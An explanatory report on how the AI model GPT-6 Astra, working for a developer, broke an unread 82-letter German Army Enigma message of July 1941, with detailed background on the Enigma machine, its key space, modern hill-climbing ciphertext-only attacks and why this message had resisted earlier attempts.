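# How GPT-6 Astra deciphered an unread Enigma message of 1941

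## The message, the Enigma machine and its keys

In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra, an AI model made by the US company OpenAI, deciphered a German Army radio message of 10 July 1941 that had resisted every attempt since 2005. The developer Carter Leffen had asked the model to try to break any of the unread messages on the website Crypto Cellar Research, and it chose an 82-letter message enciphered on an Enigma machine. The sender, who signs as Waschbusch, reports from a place called Rosenow, asks which route to march and requests an immediate answer by radio. On 15 September Leffen sent the key and the deciphered text to Frode Weierud, the cipher historian who runs the website, who confirmed both in *The MVUEH Break* (Weierud 2026).

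Weierud's page gives the developer's name as Leffer, but the press spells it Leffen. One example is Begeek's French report *Enigma* (2026), which also describes Weierud as a retired electrical engineer. The fullest press account of Leffen's own case study is IT之家's Chinese article *开发者借助OpenAI GPT-6 Astra，破译83年前德军无线电密文* (2026). According to the article, Leffen coaches product development teams at Bloomberg in New York, and the German text includes the phrases "Sofort Funkantwort" (radio reply at once) and "Angabe des Marschweges" (details of the route of march).

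A station with the call sign 2ny sent the message. The radio station of the SS-Totenkopf division's quartermaster, who was in charge of supplies, received it at 17:30 and logged it as number 172. The division was then taking part in the German invasion of the Soviet Union, in the army group that advanced through the Baltic countries towards Leningrad. IT之家 places Rosenow in Germany, which seems unlikely given that a unit was asking this division for its route in July 1941.

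GPT-6 Astra is a general-purpose model, not a codebreaking program. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, refers to June to August 2026 as the previous three months, which suggests that the model came out around the start of September. Such a model can work as an agent, which means that a person sets a goal and the model looks things up, writes and runs programs, reads the output and decides what to try next, for hours if necessary. Weierud and the press give different accounts of how much Leffen guided the model as it worked.

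### One key press

The Enigma is an electro-mechanical cipher machine with a keyboard, a panel of 26 lamps and no printer. The operator presses a letter, a lamp lights up under another letter, and someone writes that letter down. *Modern Breaking of Enigma Ciphertexts* (Ostwald and Weierud, 2017) describes the current's path from key to lamp. Pressing the key closes a switch, and current flows from a battery through the plugboard, whose cables swap pairs of letters. The current then passes through three wheels set side by side, each with 26 contacts on either face and fixed wiring that joins one face to the other. The reflector, to the left of the wheels, sends the current back through all three by another path. The current then crosses the plugboard again and reaches a lamp.

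Suppose an Enigma has the settings that Crypto Cellar Research's *German Army Enigma Keys for July 1941, Batch B* gives for 5 July 1941: wheels III, V and IV from left to right, rings at W, H and J, the standard reflector B, and ten plugboard cables (BI, CW, EQ, FX, HZ, JN, KY, MT, OV and PR). The letters AIK show in the three small windows above the wheels, and the operator presses S. The right-hand wheel first moves on one place, from K to L. With the historical wiring of those wheels, the current then takes the following path, where each letter stands for one of the 26 contacts between neighbouring parts.

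| Part of the machine | Current enters at | Current leaves at |
|---|---|---|
| Plugboard (no cable on S) | S | S |
| Right-hand wheel, IV | S | I |
| Middle wheel, V | I | O |
| Left-hand wheel, III | O | C |
| Reflector B | C | U |
| Left-hand wheel, III | U | K |
| Middle wheel, V | K | N |
| Right-hand wheel, IV | N | C |
| Plugboard (cable C–W) | C | W |

So the lamp under W lights up. If the operator presses S a second time, the right-hand wheel moves again, the current passes through different wires, and the lamp under Y lights up. This movement makes the Enigma stronger than a simple substitution cipher, in which S would become W throughout the message and a codebreaker could soon work out the text by counting how often each letter appears.

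The wheels move rather like the digits of a mileage counter. The right-hand wheel steps at every key press. Once per revolution it makes the middle wheel step, and the middle wheel moves the left-hand one in the same way. Codebreakers call each such carry a turnover. The middle wheel therefore steps every 26 letters and the left-hand wheel only about once in 650, so in most messages the left-hand wheel never moves.

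Read from the bottom up, the table shows what happens if the operator presses W with the wheels in the same position. The current enters the plugboard at W, crosses to C, runs through the same wires in the opposite direction and comes out at S. At any one position, the machine sorts the alphabet into 13 pairs and swaps the two letters of each pair, as it does here with S and W. The receiver therefore needs no separate deciphering mode. With the same setting, the receiver types the cipher text and the lamps show the German.

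The same point takes one line of algebra. Write P for the swaps on the plugboard, R for the combined effect of the three wheels from right to left, R⁻¹ for the way back, and U for the reflector. The whole substitution, read from right to left, is

E = P R⁻¹ U R P.

Applying E twice puts two copies of P side by side in the middle, and they cancel because swapping two letters twice restores them. R and R⁻¹ then cancel, and so do the two reflectors, since U also consists of swaps. The remaining factors cancel in the same way, so E is its own inverse.

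The reflector also prevents any letter from being enciphered as itself. Each of its 13 wires joins two different contacts. For S to light the S lamp, the current would have to return along the path it took out, which would require a reflector wire from C back to C, and there is none. The reflector lets the machine encipher and decipher with the same setting, but it also leaks information about the message. Wherever the cipher text has an R, the original letter cannot be R. This later let GPT-6 Astra rule out many positions for a word it had guessed.

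### The parts of the key and their number

All of this depended on the machine's initial setting, called the key, which has four parts. The Army's printed key sheets fixed three of them for the day: the wheel order, the ring setting and the plugboard connections. These three make up the daily key, which all stations on one radio network shared. The fourth part is the start position of the wheels, which the operator chose separately for each message.

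The wheel order is the choice of three wheels from a set of five and their arrangement in the machine, which gives 5 × 4 × 3, or 60, possibilities. The start position is the three letters in the windows when encipherment begins, which gives 26 × 26 × 26, or 17,576, possibilities. Ostwald and Weierud point out that only 16,900 of these matter, because the middle wheel takes an extra step whenever it moves its left-hand neighbour, so the machine skips some combinations in normal running. Their software tries all 17,576 anyway because that is simpler to program.

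Each wheel has a ring around it marked with the 26 letters, and the ring setting is the angle, one of 26, at which the operator fixes this ring relative to the wiring inside. The letter in the window is on the ring, so a W there can correspond to any of 26 positions of the wiring. The notch that causes a turnover is also on the ring. Shifting both the ring and the start letter by three places leaves the wiring where it was and changes only when the next wheel steps.

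This reduces the number of ring settings a codebreaker has to try. The left-hand wheel doesn't turn another wheel, so its ring setting can be ignored. The middle wheel's ring setting matters only if the left-hand wheel steps during the message, which seldom happens in a short message. This usually leaves only the 26 settings of the right-hand ring.

| Part of the key | Who fixed it | Settings to count |
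|---|---|---|
| Wheel order | Key sheet, for the day | 60 |
| Right-hand ring | Key sheet, for the day | 26 |
| Plugboard, ten cables | Key sheet, for the day | 150,738,274,937,250 |
| Start position | Operator, for each message | 17,576 |

The wheel order, start position and right-hand ring setting have 27,418,560 possible combinations, which a modern computer can work through. The plugboard has 150 trillion possible arrangements, more than five million times as many.

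The figure for the plugboard comes from a standard count, which computationalphilosopher sets out for any number of cables in *Decoding the Enigma Machine*. Ten cables connect 20 of the 26 letters, and there are 230,230 ways to choose those 20. The chosen letters can be lined up in 20! orders, with a cable joining the first to the second, the third to the fourth, and so on. But a cable from B to I is the same as one from I to B, and the order in which the operator plugs in the cables makes no difference, so 20! has to be divided by 2 for each of the ten cables and then by 10!. That gives 654,729,075 pairings for each choice of 20 letters, and multiplying this by 230,230 gives the figure in the table. The other six letters have no cable. On 5 July 1941 they were A, D, G, L, S and U, which is why the S in the example passed through the plugboard unchanged on its way in.

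The four parts together give about 4 × 10²¹ keys. A program testing a billion keys a second would need about 130,000 years to try them all, so nobody breaks an Enigma message that way. IT之家 gives a smaller number, 159 quintillion (1.59 × 10²⁰), because it counts only the wheel orders, start positions and plugboard settings. Including the right-hand ring multiplies that number by 26.

### How an operator set up a message

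An operator began the day by setting up the machine from the key sheet. According to the manual of the Enigma simulator at Cipher Machines and Cryptology, its users follow the same routine as a German signaller: they open the machine, take the correct wheels from the box, set their rings, insert them and plug the cables. These settings could stay in place until the key changed. For each message, the operator then had to set only the start position, but the receiver had to learn it over a radio channel on which the enemy was listening.

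In 1941 the Army enciphered the start position on the machine itself. Crypto Cellar Research illustrates this with message number 101 of 5 July 1941, whose header contains two groups, AIK and SUD, which form the indicator. The sender picked two sets of three letters, AIK and WER. With the wheels set to AIK, the sender typed WER, and the lamps showed SUD. The sender then turned the wheels to WER and enciphered the message itself.

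The receiver, whose machine had the same daily key, reversed these steps. With the wheels set to AIK, the receiver typed SUD, and the lamps lit up W, as in the table above, then E and R. The receiver then set the wheels to WER and could decipher the text. An eavesdropper could also read AIK and SUD, but could not get from SUD to WER without the wheel order, ring settings and cable connections.

By the end of message 101, the wheels had moved from WER to WLN. The middle wheel took seven steps, from E to L, and the left-hand wheel did not move. This change in position corresponds to 178 letters of cipher text.

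Operators could choose any letters they liked, but they were often lazy. Some followed patterns on the keyboard. W, E and R are neighbours in the top row of a German keyboard, and WER turns up again as the start position of a message on 10 July. TGB, a slanting line of keys, occurs on 10 and 13 July. Other operators left the wheels where the previous message had ended and used those letters as the first group of the indicator. Message 161 of 10 July ended with the wheels at DVP, and the indicator of message 162 begins with DVP. The same happened with VDJ in messages 167 and 168.

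Before encipherment, someone had to rewrite the text using only the 26 letters of the alphabet. Army messages use X for a full stop or a space, spell out numbers, and replace the common pairs CH and CK with Q, so "nicht" (not) becomes "niqt". Regulations limited a message to 250 letters, but about one in fifty surviving messages from this part of the front is longer.

### The group that names a message

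Message 101 was sent in five-letter groups, beginning DEROP AQDEG MQTRR JYMHB. The cipher text starts with AQDEG. DEROP is a label that told the receiving operator which key the sender had used. The Germans called it the *Kenngruppe*, and English-speaking codebreakers called it the discriminant. Typing DEROP into a simulator before the cipher text produces only nonsense, because the wheels will have moved five places too far before the first letter of AQDEG. The German Army stopped using these groups on 1 September 1943.

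Modern codebreakers name a message after the group because it comes at the start and is easy to find, a custom that Ostwald and Weierud call handy. The message that GPT-6 Astra read is therefore called MVUEH, and another message from the same day, which is important later in this report, is called SIPVX. These names are not always unique. Messages 138 and 140, both of 9 July, begin with WEUWY, so it is safer to give the log number as well, as in Message 172 (MVUEH) and Message 173 (SIPVX).

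A shared daily key was convenient for a network with dozens of stations, but it was also the network's great weakness. Once codebreakers at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, had broken one message, they could usually read all the others the network had sent that day, often hundreds. With the daily key, they could decipher the second group of each message's indicator, just as the intended receiver did, and find its start position.

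Weierud and the codebreaker Geoff Sullivan used the same approach decades later, and it worked for most of the messages from 10 July 1941. Their key list, last updated in August 2017, includes seven messages from that date that the day's key decrypts, one of them in two parts. It gives the indicator and start position for each. The list also includes Message 173, which has its own key. For Message 172, it gives the indicator, GTA KCI, but no start position.

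## Breaking an Enigma message when none of its text is known

Without the daily key, the indicator GTA KCI is no use to a codebreaker, who has only the enciphered letters to work with. A ciphertext-only attack is a search that uses those letters alone, with no guess at the content. Bletchley Park's staff instead started from a guessed piece of text, and they usually knew where a message had come from and which service had sent it. According to Crypto Cellar Research's *Breaking German Wehrmacht Ciphers*, Sullivan and Weierud had no such information about their messages and could only guess from the look of the forms that the messages came from the Army.

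The attack works because a nearly correct plugboard is useful and a nearly correct wheel position is not. If one wheel is a single step out, the output is nonsense, so a program has to try all 27 million combinations of wheel order, start position and right-hand ring. But if the wheels are right and six of the ten cables are too, about half the letters come out correctly. A program can therefore look for the cables one at a time, as long as it can measure whether a change has made the output more like German. It proceeds as follows:

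1. Set the wheels to one of the 27 million combinations and leave the plugboard empty.
2. Decipher the message and score the output.
3. Connect two letters with a cable and decipher again. Keep the cable if the score rises, and otherwise take it out.
4. Go through all the pairs of letters in this way, and note the final score.
5. Move on to the next combination. At the end, read the texts with the highest scores.

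Steps 2 to 4 are a hill climb. The program only makes changes that raise the score, so it can get stuck on a wrong solution that no small change improves.

### Two ways to score a text

The simplest score is the index of coincidence, which the cryptologist William Friedman published in 1920. It is the probability that two letters picked at random from a text are the same. For a text of N letters in which the i-th letter of the alphabet occurs fᵢ times,

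IC = Σ fᵢ(fᵢ − 1) / N(N − 1).

BOTKB, a message of 14 September 1941, has 69 letters. The letter N occurs eight times in the German text and adds 8 × 7, or 56, to the sum. The total for all letters is 230, and dividing it by 69 × 68 gives an index of 4.9%. Random letters average 3.8%, or 1 in 26, while Ostwald and Weierud found an average of about 6.1% for Army messages. Crypto Cellar Research explains the index as a measure of how rough the letter distribution is. In Army messages it is quite rough, since E makes up about 13% of the text and Y less than a quarter of a per cent.

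The index does not depend on which letters are common. Swapping every E in a text with every K leaves the index unchanged, so it is useful while most of the cables are still missing.

Trigram scoring, by contrast, measures how closely the output resembles German. The program uses a table of how often each trigram, or sequence of three letters, occurs in known messages, and adds up the logarithms of those frequencies for every trigram in the output. The table has to come from text similar to the message. Sullivan and Weierud (2005), in *Breaking German Army Ciphers*, first used ordinary German and got much better results after switching to deciphered Enigma messages. The most common trigrams in those messages are EIN, INS, FUE and ZWO, mostly fragments of spelled-out numbers. AQT, from the Army's spelling of "acht" (eight), is also common, though it hardly ever occurs in normal German.

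### From 1,463 letters to 214

James Gillogly published the first attack of this kind in 1995. To save computing time, he left the plugboard empty at first and kept the rings fixed. He deciphered the message at each of the 60 × 17,576 combinations of wheel order and start position, about a million, and kept those with the highest index of coincidence. He then adjusted the rings, and after that searched for the cables by hill climbing. The method worked on messages of about 300 letters if the key had no more than six cables. His one success with ten cables needed a message of 1,463 letters, nearly six times the Army's limit on message length.

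Heidi Williams improved on this in 2000 with an English test message of about 500 letters and ten cables. But she left the six most common letters in English without cables, which made the message easier to break than a real one.

Sullivan and Weierud had more than 500 genuine messages, nearly all of them much shorter. They ran the hill climb at every wheel setting, not just the promising ones. There are 325 pairs of letters to try, and if either letter already has a cable, the program has to compare several arrangements. For example, if B and W are connected when the program tests B and P, it has to choose between B–W, B–P and P–W. One pass through the pairs took more than 600 trial decipherments. Their program made two passes, the first scored by the index of coincidence and the second by trigrams, so a full search took about 33 billion decipherments.

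It first succeeded on 17 March 2003, with a message of 13 July 1941 called FHPQX. In it, the SS-Totenkopf division complains to Tank Group 4 that it can't move into its quarters because two other divisions are in the way. The message was a lucky choice because it has 214 letters, very few errors and an unusually high index of 6.76%.

Sullivan and Weierud later repeated the climb with the wheels already at the correct setting and printed a log of it. With no cables, the index was 3.8%, the same as for random letters, so it didn't yet distinguish the correct setting from a wrong one. The program found the cable A–D at the fourth trial but didn't find a second correct one until trial 228. It correctly connected G and Y at trial 263 but removed that cable at trial 295. By the end of the first pass it had seven of the ten cables. The trigram pass found E–H and L–R, then restored G–Y at trial 892.

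The program broke 20 to 50% of the messages of suitable length. Adding a middle pass scored on pairs of letters raised this to about 75%, and Sullivan and Weierud could nearly always find a day's key if the day had at least three messages. With the extra pass, one wheel order took up to 70 minutes on a PC of the period, instead of 10 to 15.

Chance also played a part. Some messages that the program had failed to break would break if it skipped the first letter or the first few. Typically 3 to 10 of 25 such starting points worked, and no one could tell beforehand which. By 2005 only 12 of the roughly 740 message parts in the batches attacked remained unbroken, and five of those were suspected to come from machines with differently wired wheels.

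### What comes through an empty plugboard

A climb that starts with no cables already has six letters correct, because the German key used only ten cables and left six letters unplugged. Ostwald and Weierud worked out how this affects the output when the wheels are right.

Enigma never enciphers a letter as itself, so there are 26 × 25, or 650, possible pairs of cipher letter and original letter. In 30 of these pairs, neither letter has a cable in the true key, so the missing cables make no difference. In another 20, a cable joins the two letters, and the two missing swaps cancel out. On average, about 16 more pairs come out right by chance. In total, 10.1% of the letters come out right.

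In a further 120 combinations, or 18.5%, the cipher letter has no cable but the original letter does. In the example from 5 July 1941, the wheels turned S into C, and the cable between C and W turned C into W. Without the cable, the output is C instead of W. This error is consistent, because any other W in the text also becomes C if its cipher letter has no cable. The remaining 71.4% of letters enter the wheels at the wrong contact and come out as noise.

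The same count can be repeated with some of the cables correctly in place:

| Correct cables | Correct letters | Consistent substitutes | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.1% | 18.5% | 71.4% |
| 2 | 17.8% | 24.6% | 57.6% |
| 4 | 30.6% | 25.8% | 43.5% |
| 6 | 48.6% | 22.2% | 29.2% |
| 8 | 71.7% | 13.5% | 14.7% |
| 10 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

This explains why the passes use the index of coincidence first and trigrams later. At the start, three neighbouring letters are all correct only about once in a thousand times, so a trigram score gives almost no guidance. The index of coincidence can also make use of the substitutes, which at first outnumber the correct letters. From the fourth cable on, the correct letters outnumber the substitutes, and trigrams become the better guide. Ostwald and Weierud write that the rest is easy after four correct plugs have been found.

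It also explains why Gillogly needed such long messages. The index compares letters two at a time, and with no cables both letters are substitutes in only about 3% of pairs. That effect is too small to distinguish from chance variation in a 200-letter text, but it can show up over 1,463 letters.

Starting with ten random cables would be worse than starting with none, since most would be wrong and the program would have to remove them. The six letters without cables make the break much faster. When Ostwald and Weierud enciphered the text of FHPQX again with 13 cables, which leaves no letter unconnected, the time to break it rose from about ten minutes per wheel order to about six hours.

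### Why some short messages break and others don't

About 30% of the surviving messages have fewer than 80 letters. Ostwald and Weierud focused on these in 2017 and found that a message's length was a poor guide to how hard it would be to break.

| Message (1941) | Letters | Index of the German text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PFCXY, 2 September | 36 | 8.25% | Broke; full search in under three days |
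| YYBRW, 21 August | 46 | 7.05% | Broke; full search in about 28 hours |
| HODSN, 6 September | 48 | 6.91% | Broke fairly easily |
| BOTKB, 14 September | 69 | 4.90% | Nearly unbreakable |
| ABPQX, 24 September | 76 | 4.95% | Nearly unbreakable |

PFCXY was only a test, because the key for that day was already known from a longer message. YYBRW took 28 hours on one desktop PC running eight copies of the program at once.

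BOTKB looks like an ordinary message that mentions the supply services, gives a place name twice and ends with the name of an officer, Hartjenstein. But it has only five Es, where nine would be normal, and its letters are spread unusually evenly, so its true text scores only about 4.9%. Random texts of 69 letters average 3.8%, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. If their scores follow a bell curve, something like 100,000 of the 27 million wheel settings would score at least as well as the true text by chance. A climb also has to start with only the 29% of the true text that comes through an empty plugboard in some form.

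Ostwald and Weierud tried other statistics and found that each worked on some messages and failed on others. They concluded that there is no reliable way to recognise the first few correct cables in a short message. Instead, they had the program begin a separate climb from every possible first cable for the most useful letters. E can be connected to any of 25 letters or to none, which gives 26 starting points. Doing the same for E, N, R, X, S and I gives 136. At least one of these must include a correct cable or a letter correctly left without one, and each climb is quick because the text is short. Trying every combination of two cables would have taken far too long, because it would have meant 44,850 starting points at each wheel setting.

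With the 136 starting points they broke CFYZR, a 72-letter message that nobody had read before. It is the only Enigma message known from 14 July 1941, so the key could not be recovered from a longer message. The German key sheets never put a wheel in the same place on two days running and seldom repeated a wheel order within a month, so the known keys for other days in July reduced the 60 possible wheel orders to 24. Testing each one took 28 hours on one processor core, and with four cores running in parallel they broke the message in just under five days.

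Klaus Schmeh reported the result on his codebreaking blog (Schmeh, 2017), where the reader George Lasry commented that it solved a problem "previously considered as intractable". Ostwald and Weierud replied that trying out the first cables had been decisive, more so than any improvement in the scoring.

### Garbles and the left-hand wheel

Real messages also contain errors, called garbles. A German operator could mistype a letter or mishear the Morse code, and modern codebreakers add more errors when they copy faint pencil writing from poor photocopies. A third of the texts that Ostwald and Weierud studied have at most two wrong letters. Many others have 5 to 20% of their letters wrong, and a few have 30% or more.

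A wrong cipher letter spoils only one letter of the German, because the wheels move the same way whatever the letter is. A missing letter turns the rest of the output into nonsense, because the program's wheels are one step behind from that point on.

Garbles limit how the program can score a text. Six-letter sequences distinguish German from noise far better than three-letter sequences (trigrams), and Ostwald had used them successfully on an error-free text in a different kind of cipher. But if 20% of letters are wrong, only about a quarter of the six-letter sequences remain intact, compared with half of the trigrams, so trigrams were the compromise. Garbles do the most damage in short messages, which have few trigrams to begin with. A text of 46 letters contains 44 trigrams, and a single wrong letter can spoil three of them.

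The programs also assume that the left-hand wheel stays still, so that they can ignore the middle ring. This assumption fails for about 10% of messages of 80 letters or fewer and, according to Sullivan and Weierud, for one in three of the longest permitted messages. A step in the middle of a message garbles half the text, but one near the beginning or end does little harm. In FHPQX, the wheel stepped right after the first letter, and the program lost only that letter.

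Initial attempts to break XNRLR, an urgent message of 18 July 1941 about howitzer ammunition, failed even though it has 177 letters. Ostwald and Weierud suspected that the left-hand wheel had stepped partway through, so they cut the text into two overlapping halves and attacked each separately. The first half broke easily and showed that the wheel had stepped at the 81st letter. The full text also had 30 garbles. In message 172, the left-hand wheel stepped at the 72nd letter, and Weierud thinks this may have helped to protect the message from being broken.

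### The thirteen-minute demonstration

Press reports often suggest that a modern computer can break any Enigma message at once. A well-known example concerns a demonstration that a company called Enigma Pattern staged at the Imperial War Museum in London on 1 December 2017. Its program ran on 2,000 virtual servers rented from the cloud company DigitalOcean and found the key to a test message in 12 minutes and 50 seconds. DigitalOcean's *How 2000 Droplets Broke the Enigma Code in 13 Minutes* compares this with the years it took Alan Turing, and puts the cost at $7.

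The team's task was very different from deciphering a real Army message. *Breaking the Enigma* (Dent-Spargo, 2018) reports that the team simulated a four-wheel naval Enigma with only "one pair of plugs". One cable can be connected in 325 ways, compared with 150 trillion for ten cables. Alphr's *How AI could have cracked the Enigma code* gives the test sentence as "Deutsch ist eine schöne Sprache" (German is a beautiful language), which has fewer than 30 letters and no garbles.

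There were so few keys that the program could try them all, at 41 million a second. Published figures for the total number of keys range from 15 billion to 53 billion. Lukasz Kuncewicz, the company's head of data science, told Dent-Spargo in an interview that it was 32 billion, and only that figure fits the speed and the running time. At the same speed, trying every key of a three-wheel Army machine with ten cables would take about three million years.

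Artificial intelligence had a small part in Enigma Pattern's attack. A quick check on pairs of letters threw out more than 99% of the candidate texts, and a neural network trained on the Grimms' fairy tales picked out the German from the rest. Enigma Pattern's technical notes, *EnigmaCode*, suggest adding a method for guessing the plugs so that the program could handle more of them, which is the hard part of breaking real messages. TechRadar's *We watched an AI crack the Enigma code* called the event a marketing stunt.

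In May 2025 Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, said that Enigma "wouldn't stand up to modern computing". The Express Tribune's headline, *AI would crack second world war Enigma code in seconds, say experts* (2025), made a much stronger claim than he did, though the article itself gives the time in minutes.

Wooldridge is right about the machine in general. Codebreakers with ordinary PCs have read almost all the surviving 1941 messages in the Crypto Cellar collection and all those from 1945. Even "seconds" can be true if part of the text is known. Given the words "Siegfried Siegfried", Ostwald and Weierud's imitation of the wartime Bombe found the ten cables of FHPQX in seconds. But without any known text, they needed between one and five days for each short message they broke, and they failed to break some.

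More computers would shorten those days, but they can't distinguish the right answer if its score is no better than that of noise. The developer's case study, *MVUEH*, says that the 82 letters of Message 172 were too few for scoring by language statistics to be dependable, and that "more brute force alone was not a useful plan".

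## Choosing the message and why it had stayed unread

Message 172 belongs to a collection of about 500 German radio messages sent between 22 June and 22 October 1941, the first four months of the invasion of the Soviet Union. All the units involved served in Army Group North, and many of the messages went to or from the SS-Totenkopf division. Most of them deal with supplies and transport. Ostwald and Weierud give the median length as 103 letters, so Message 172, at 82 letters, is somewhat short but not unusual.

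### From a private estate to a public challenge

The messages survive on the printed forms that German radio operators filled in by hand. Waldemar Werther, who had deciphered Soviet signals for the German Air Force during the war, kept them until his death in the late 1980s. Nobody knows how he got them, but Sullivan and Weierud think he probably did so after the war, when he worked in signals intelligence for the French and then for the new German Air Force. As he had wished, his widow gave them to the researcher Michael van der Meulen. Gillogly received copies of some of them in 1996 and began to transcribe them, but Weierud writes in a blog post that he never heard of Gillogly breaking any. Weierud got his own selection in February 2001.

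British codebreakers probably never read this traffic during the war. Ostwald and Weierud suspect it used the German Army's eastern supply key. Bletchley Park called that key Kite and first broke it on 2 January 1942, more than two months after the last message in the collection.

The forms contain information that no eavesdropper could have heard. For example, an operator called See handled a message on 3 October 1941, and the letters SEE appear in the left-hand margin of the form. Sullivan and Weierud (2006) list SEE as the start position of that message.

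But Sullivan and Weierud had only photocopies, some so dark that they had to make educated guesses at faint letters. Incoming messages, including message 172, were worse than outgoing ones because the operator had taken them down from Morse code and often made serious mistakes.

Sullivan and Weierud wanted other people to try breaking real messages, so they posted some that they had already read and thought fairly easy, along with those they had failed to break. Crypto Cellar Research describes the unread messages as a challenge and as a way to keep the M4 Message Breaking Project alive, in which Stefan Krah used a network of computers to attack German naval messages. Ostwald, whom the website at first called only Olaf, was the most persistent of the readers who took up the challenge. In 2011 Sullivan and Weierud gave him access to all the scanned forms and left the codebreaking to him.

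Message 172 went online in 2005, according to the headline of *ChatGPT-6 Astra cracks 85-year-old 1941 Enigma-coded message in two days* (Tyson, 2026). In an article of July 2005, Sullivan and Weierud wrote that they had not yet transcribed or tried to break the batch it belongs to, some 50 message parts from July 1941, so attempts to break it can hardly have begun much earlier. Nobody deciphered the message for 85 years (IT之家 gives the figure as 83), but for most of that time probably no codebreaker was working on it.

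### What was still unread in July 2026

On 27 July 2026, *Overview of still unbroken 1941 Messages* (Sullivan, Ostwald and Weierud, 2026) listed 14 messages. The lengths below leave out the five-letter group at the start of each message.

| Date (1941) | Message | Letters | Remarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 June | 3 (EHSTQ) | 52 | |
| 28 June | 53 (RXPSB) | 99 | |
| 3 July | 87 (KLJBO) | 50 | |
| 5 July | 100 (LXACA) | 20 | Fails on the day's key |
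| 9 July | 138 (WEUWY) | 48 | Fails on the day's key; "same as 140" |
| 10 July | 172 (MVUEH) | 82 | Fails on the day's key |
| 11 July | 187 (AWTZK) | 49 | |
| 11 July | 189 (ZNLZT) | 69 | |
| 20 July | 242 (JBIYH) | 55 | |
| 31 July | 285 (FMNGI) | 58 | |
| 30 September | 8 (BYQMZ) | 167 | Possibly a different machine |
| 30 September | 11 (FKQLZ) | 107 | Possibly a different machine |
| 30 September | 12 (XFEDT) | 97 | Possibly a different machine |
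| 2 October | 8 (ALGXZ) | 67 | Marked as broken on 1 August 2026 |

CryptoCellar's *The Ultimate Enigma Challenge* warns that the three messages of 30 September may come from a machine with differently wired wheels, in which case they are probably impossible to break, even though their length makes them look like the easiest targets. Their operators' names don't occur on the other 1941 forms, and their radio frequencies are lower than the Army normally used. This could be because the German police ran the network, though there is no other evidence for that.

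That leaves 11 messages that probably come from an ordinary Army Enigma. Most have fewer than 60 letters. LXACA has 20, which is close to the length below which Ostwald and Weierud consider a message virtually unbreakable without outside help. Only RXPSB is longer than message 172.

The list went out of date within days. CryptoCellar's *German Army Enigma Messages*, updated on 1 August, already marks ALGXZ as broken.

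### Two messages that failed on the day's key

Once codebreakers have a day's key, testing it on another message from that day takes almost no work. But if the message's indicator contains an error, the test fails even when the key is right. Sullivan and Weierud therefore had a program that kept the rest of the key fixed and tried all 17,576 start positions. They called it a dud-buster. A "dud" is a message that won't decipher because its indicator is wrong.

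The key for 10 July decrypted neither message 172 nor message 173. In a note to its key list, Crypto Cellar Research suspected that both came from a different radio network with its own key.

On 9 June 2017 Alex Shovkoplyas broke message 173. Its key has little in common with the day's key beyond the wheel order, although Weierud says it "differed slightly". All three rings are at different letters (MRP instead of JQH), and none of the ten cables connects the same two letters. The new key didn't decrypt message 172 either. In July 2026 message 172 was still listed as unread and "probably" on a different key.

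Crypto Cellar Research's pages differ on the wheel order that message 173 shared with the day's key. The key list, last updated in 2017, gives 521, while Weierud's 2026 account gives 512. The start and end positions in the key list fit 521. In message 176 the wheels went from WER to XJC, so the left-hand wheel stepped once while the middle wheel went from E to J. Sullivan and Weierud's 2005 article puts the turnover of wheel II at E and that of wheel I at Q, so the middle wheel was II. In message 161 the middle wheel went from O to V, passing Q, but the left-hand wheel didn't move, as it would have with wheel I in the middle. So 512 is probably a mistake.

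### What the solution revealed

The key of message 172 turned out to be different from both of the others. Even the wheel order was different, at 253 (wheels II, V and III from left to right). The usual way to read a short message is to find the day's key from a longer one, but no other message is known to use the same key as message 172.

It also made guesses about the wheel order risky. Trying the order that message 173 shared with the rest of the day's traffic would have failed on message 172, though it was the natural first guess. The rule that a wheel never stayed in the same place on consecutive days didn't help either, because it applies to successive keys of one network. A careful search therefore had to cover all 60 wheel orders. At the speed of Ostwald and Weierud's attack on the 72-letter message CFYZR, this would take their four-core PC about two and a half weeks, which is slow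 but feasible for a hobbyist.

The published cipher text also contained several errors, which Weierud attributes to the transcription from the original form. Five scattered errors could spoil 15 of the message's 80 trigrams. A program that scores trigrams can still find the correct solution, though it stands out less from the noise. A search based on guessed words is more fragile, since one wrong cipher letter under the guess can make the program reject the true key. According to IT之家, GPT-6 Astra's work included comparing doubtful letters.

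Another message shows how much damage a bad copy can do. In July 2026 Weierud announced that research in the Bundesarchiv, the German Federal Archives, had uncovered several collections of radio messages, some enciphered and some in plain German. One collection came from the SS-Totenkopf division's supply command. Many of its messages had gone to the quartermaster's station, which also received message 172, so Weierud could compare the sender's copies with the receiver's. All the messages that were new to the project have since been broken.

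One of the duplicates was ALQFI, a message of 28 August 1941 that nobody had managed to decipher. The sender's copy has the start position, "abc", in the margin. Using this copy, the project read the message on 14 July 2026. It reports that columns are on the march by way of Staraya Russa. CryptoCellar attributes the earlier failure to differences between the two copies. Of the first 50 cipher letters, 22 don't match. The sequence XEIN begins at the ninth letter in the old copy and at the tenth in the new one, and the two copies don't line up again until the 17th letter.

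ADAFU, a message of 16 September 1941, was missing a single letter, a Z, from the middle of its text. A program with the right key would therefore have produced German for the first half and nonsense for the rest. The project has since restored the letter and read the message.

The remaining difficulty with message 172 was the movement of the left-hand wheel, which stepped at the 72nd letter. A program that assumes this wheel stays still can get at most the first 71 letters right, and the last 11 come out as noise. The index of coincidence compares letters in pairs, so these 11 letters weaken it by spoiling about a quarter of the pairs in the 82-letter text. A program can allow for the step by also trying all 26 settings of the middle ring, but this would make the search 26 times as long, extending it from two and a half weeks to more than a year.

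Weierud says only that the copying errors and the turnover "may have prevented an earlier break", and his caution seems right. The first part of XNRLR, the howitzer message that Ostwald and Weierud cut in two, had only 90 letters, with several garbles and a turnover near the end. It still broke "surprisingly easily", at about four hours per wheel order. So errors and a late turnover don't by themselves prevent a break in a message of about this length. Chance may have mattered as much, since some texts happen to have letter frequencies that make them hard to distinguish from noise.

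### Why the model picked message 172

GPT-6 Astra could not have known about the wheel order or the turnover when it chose the message. Weierud writes that the model went through the unread messages on the website and decided message 172 was the most promising. It also quickly suspected that the text of message 173 might be related. He gives no further reasons, but the published lists suggest why message 172 was a sensible choice.

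The model could have picked the longest message, BYQMZ, but according to the website it may come from an unknown machine. RXPSB was also longer than message 172, but its published cipher text has gaps in two places. Someone had already read message 173, which was next to message 172 in the log. A note in the key list mentions both messages and suggests that they came from the same foreign network. If so, the text of message 173 might hint at the subject of message 172. Message 138 also had a possible companion, because the list describes it as the same as message 140, but it has only 48 letters.

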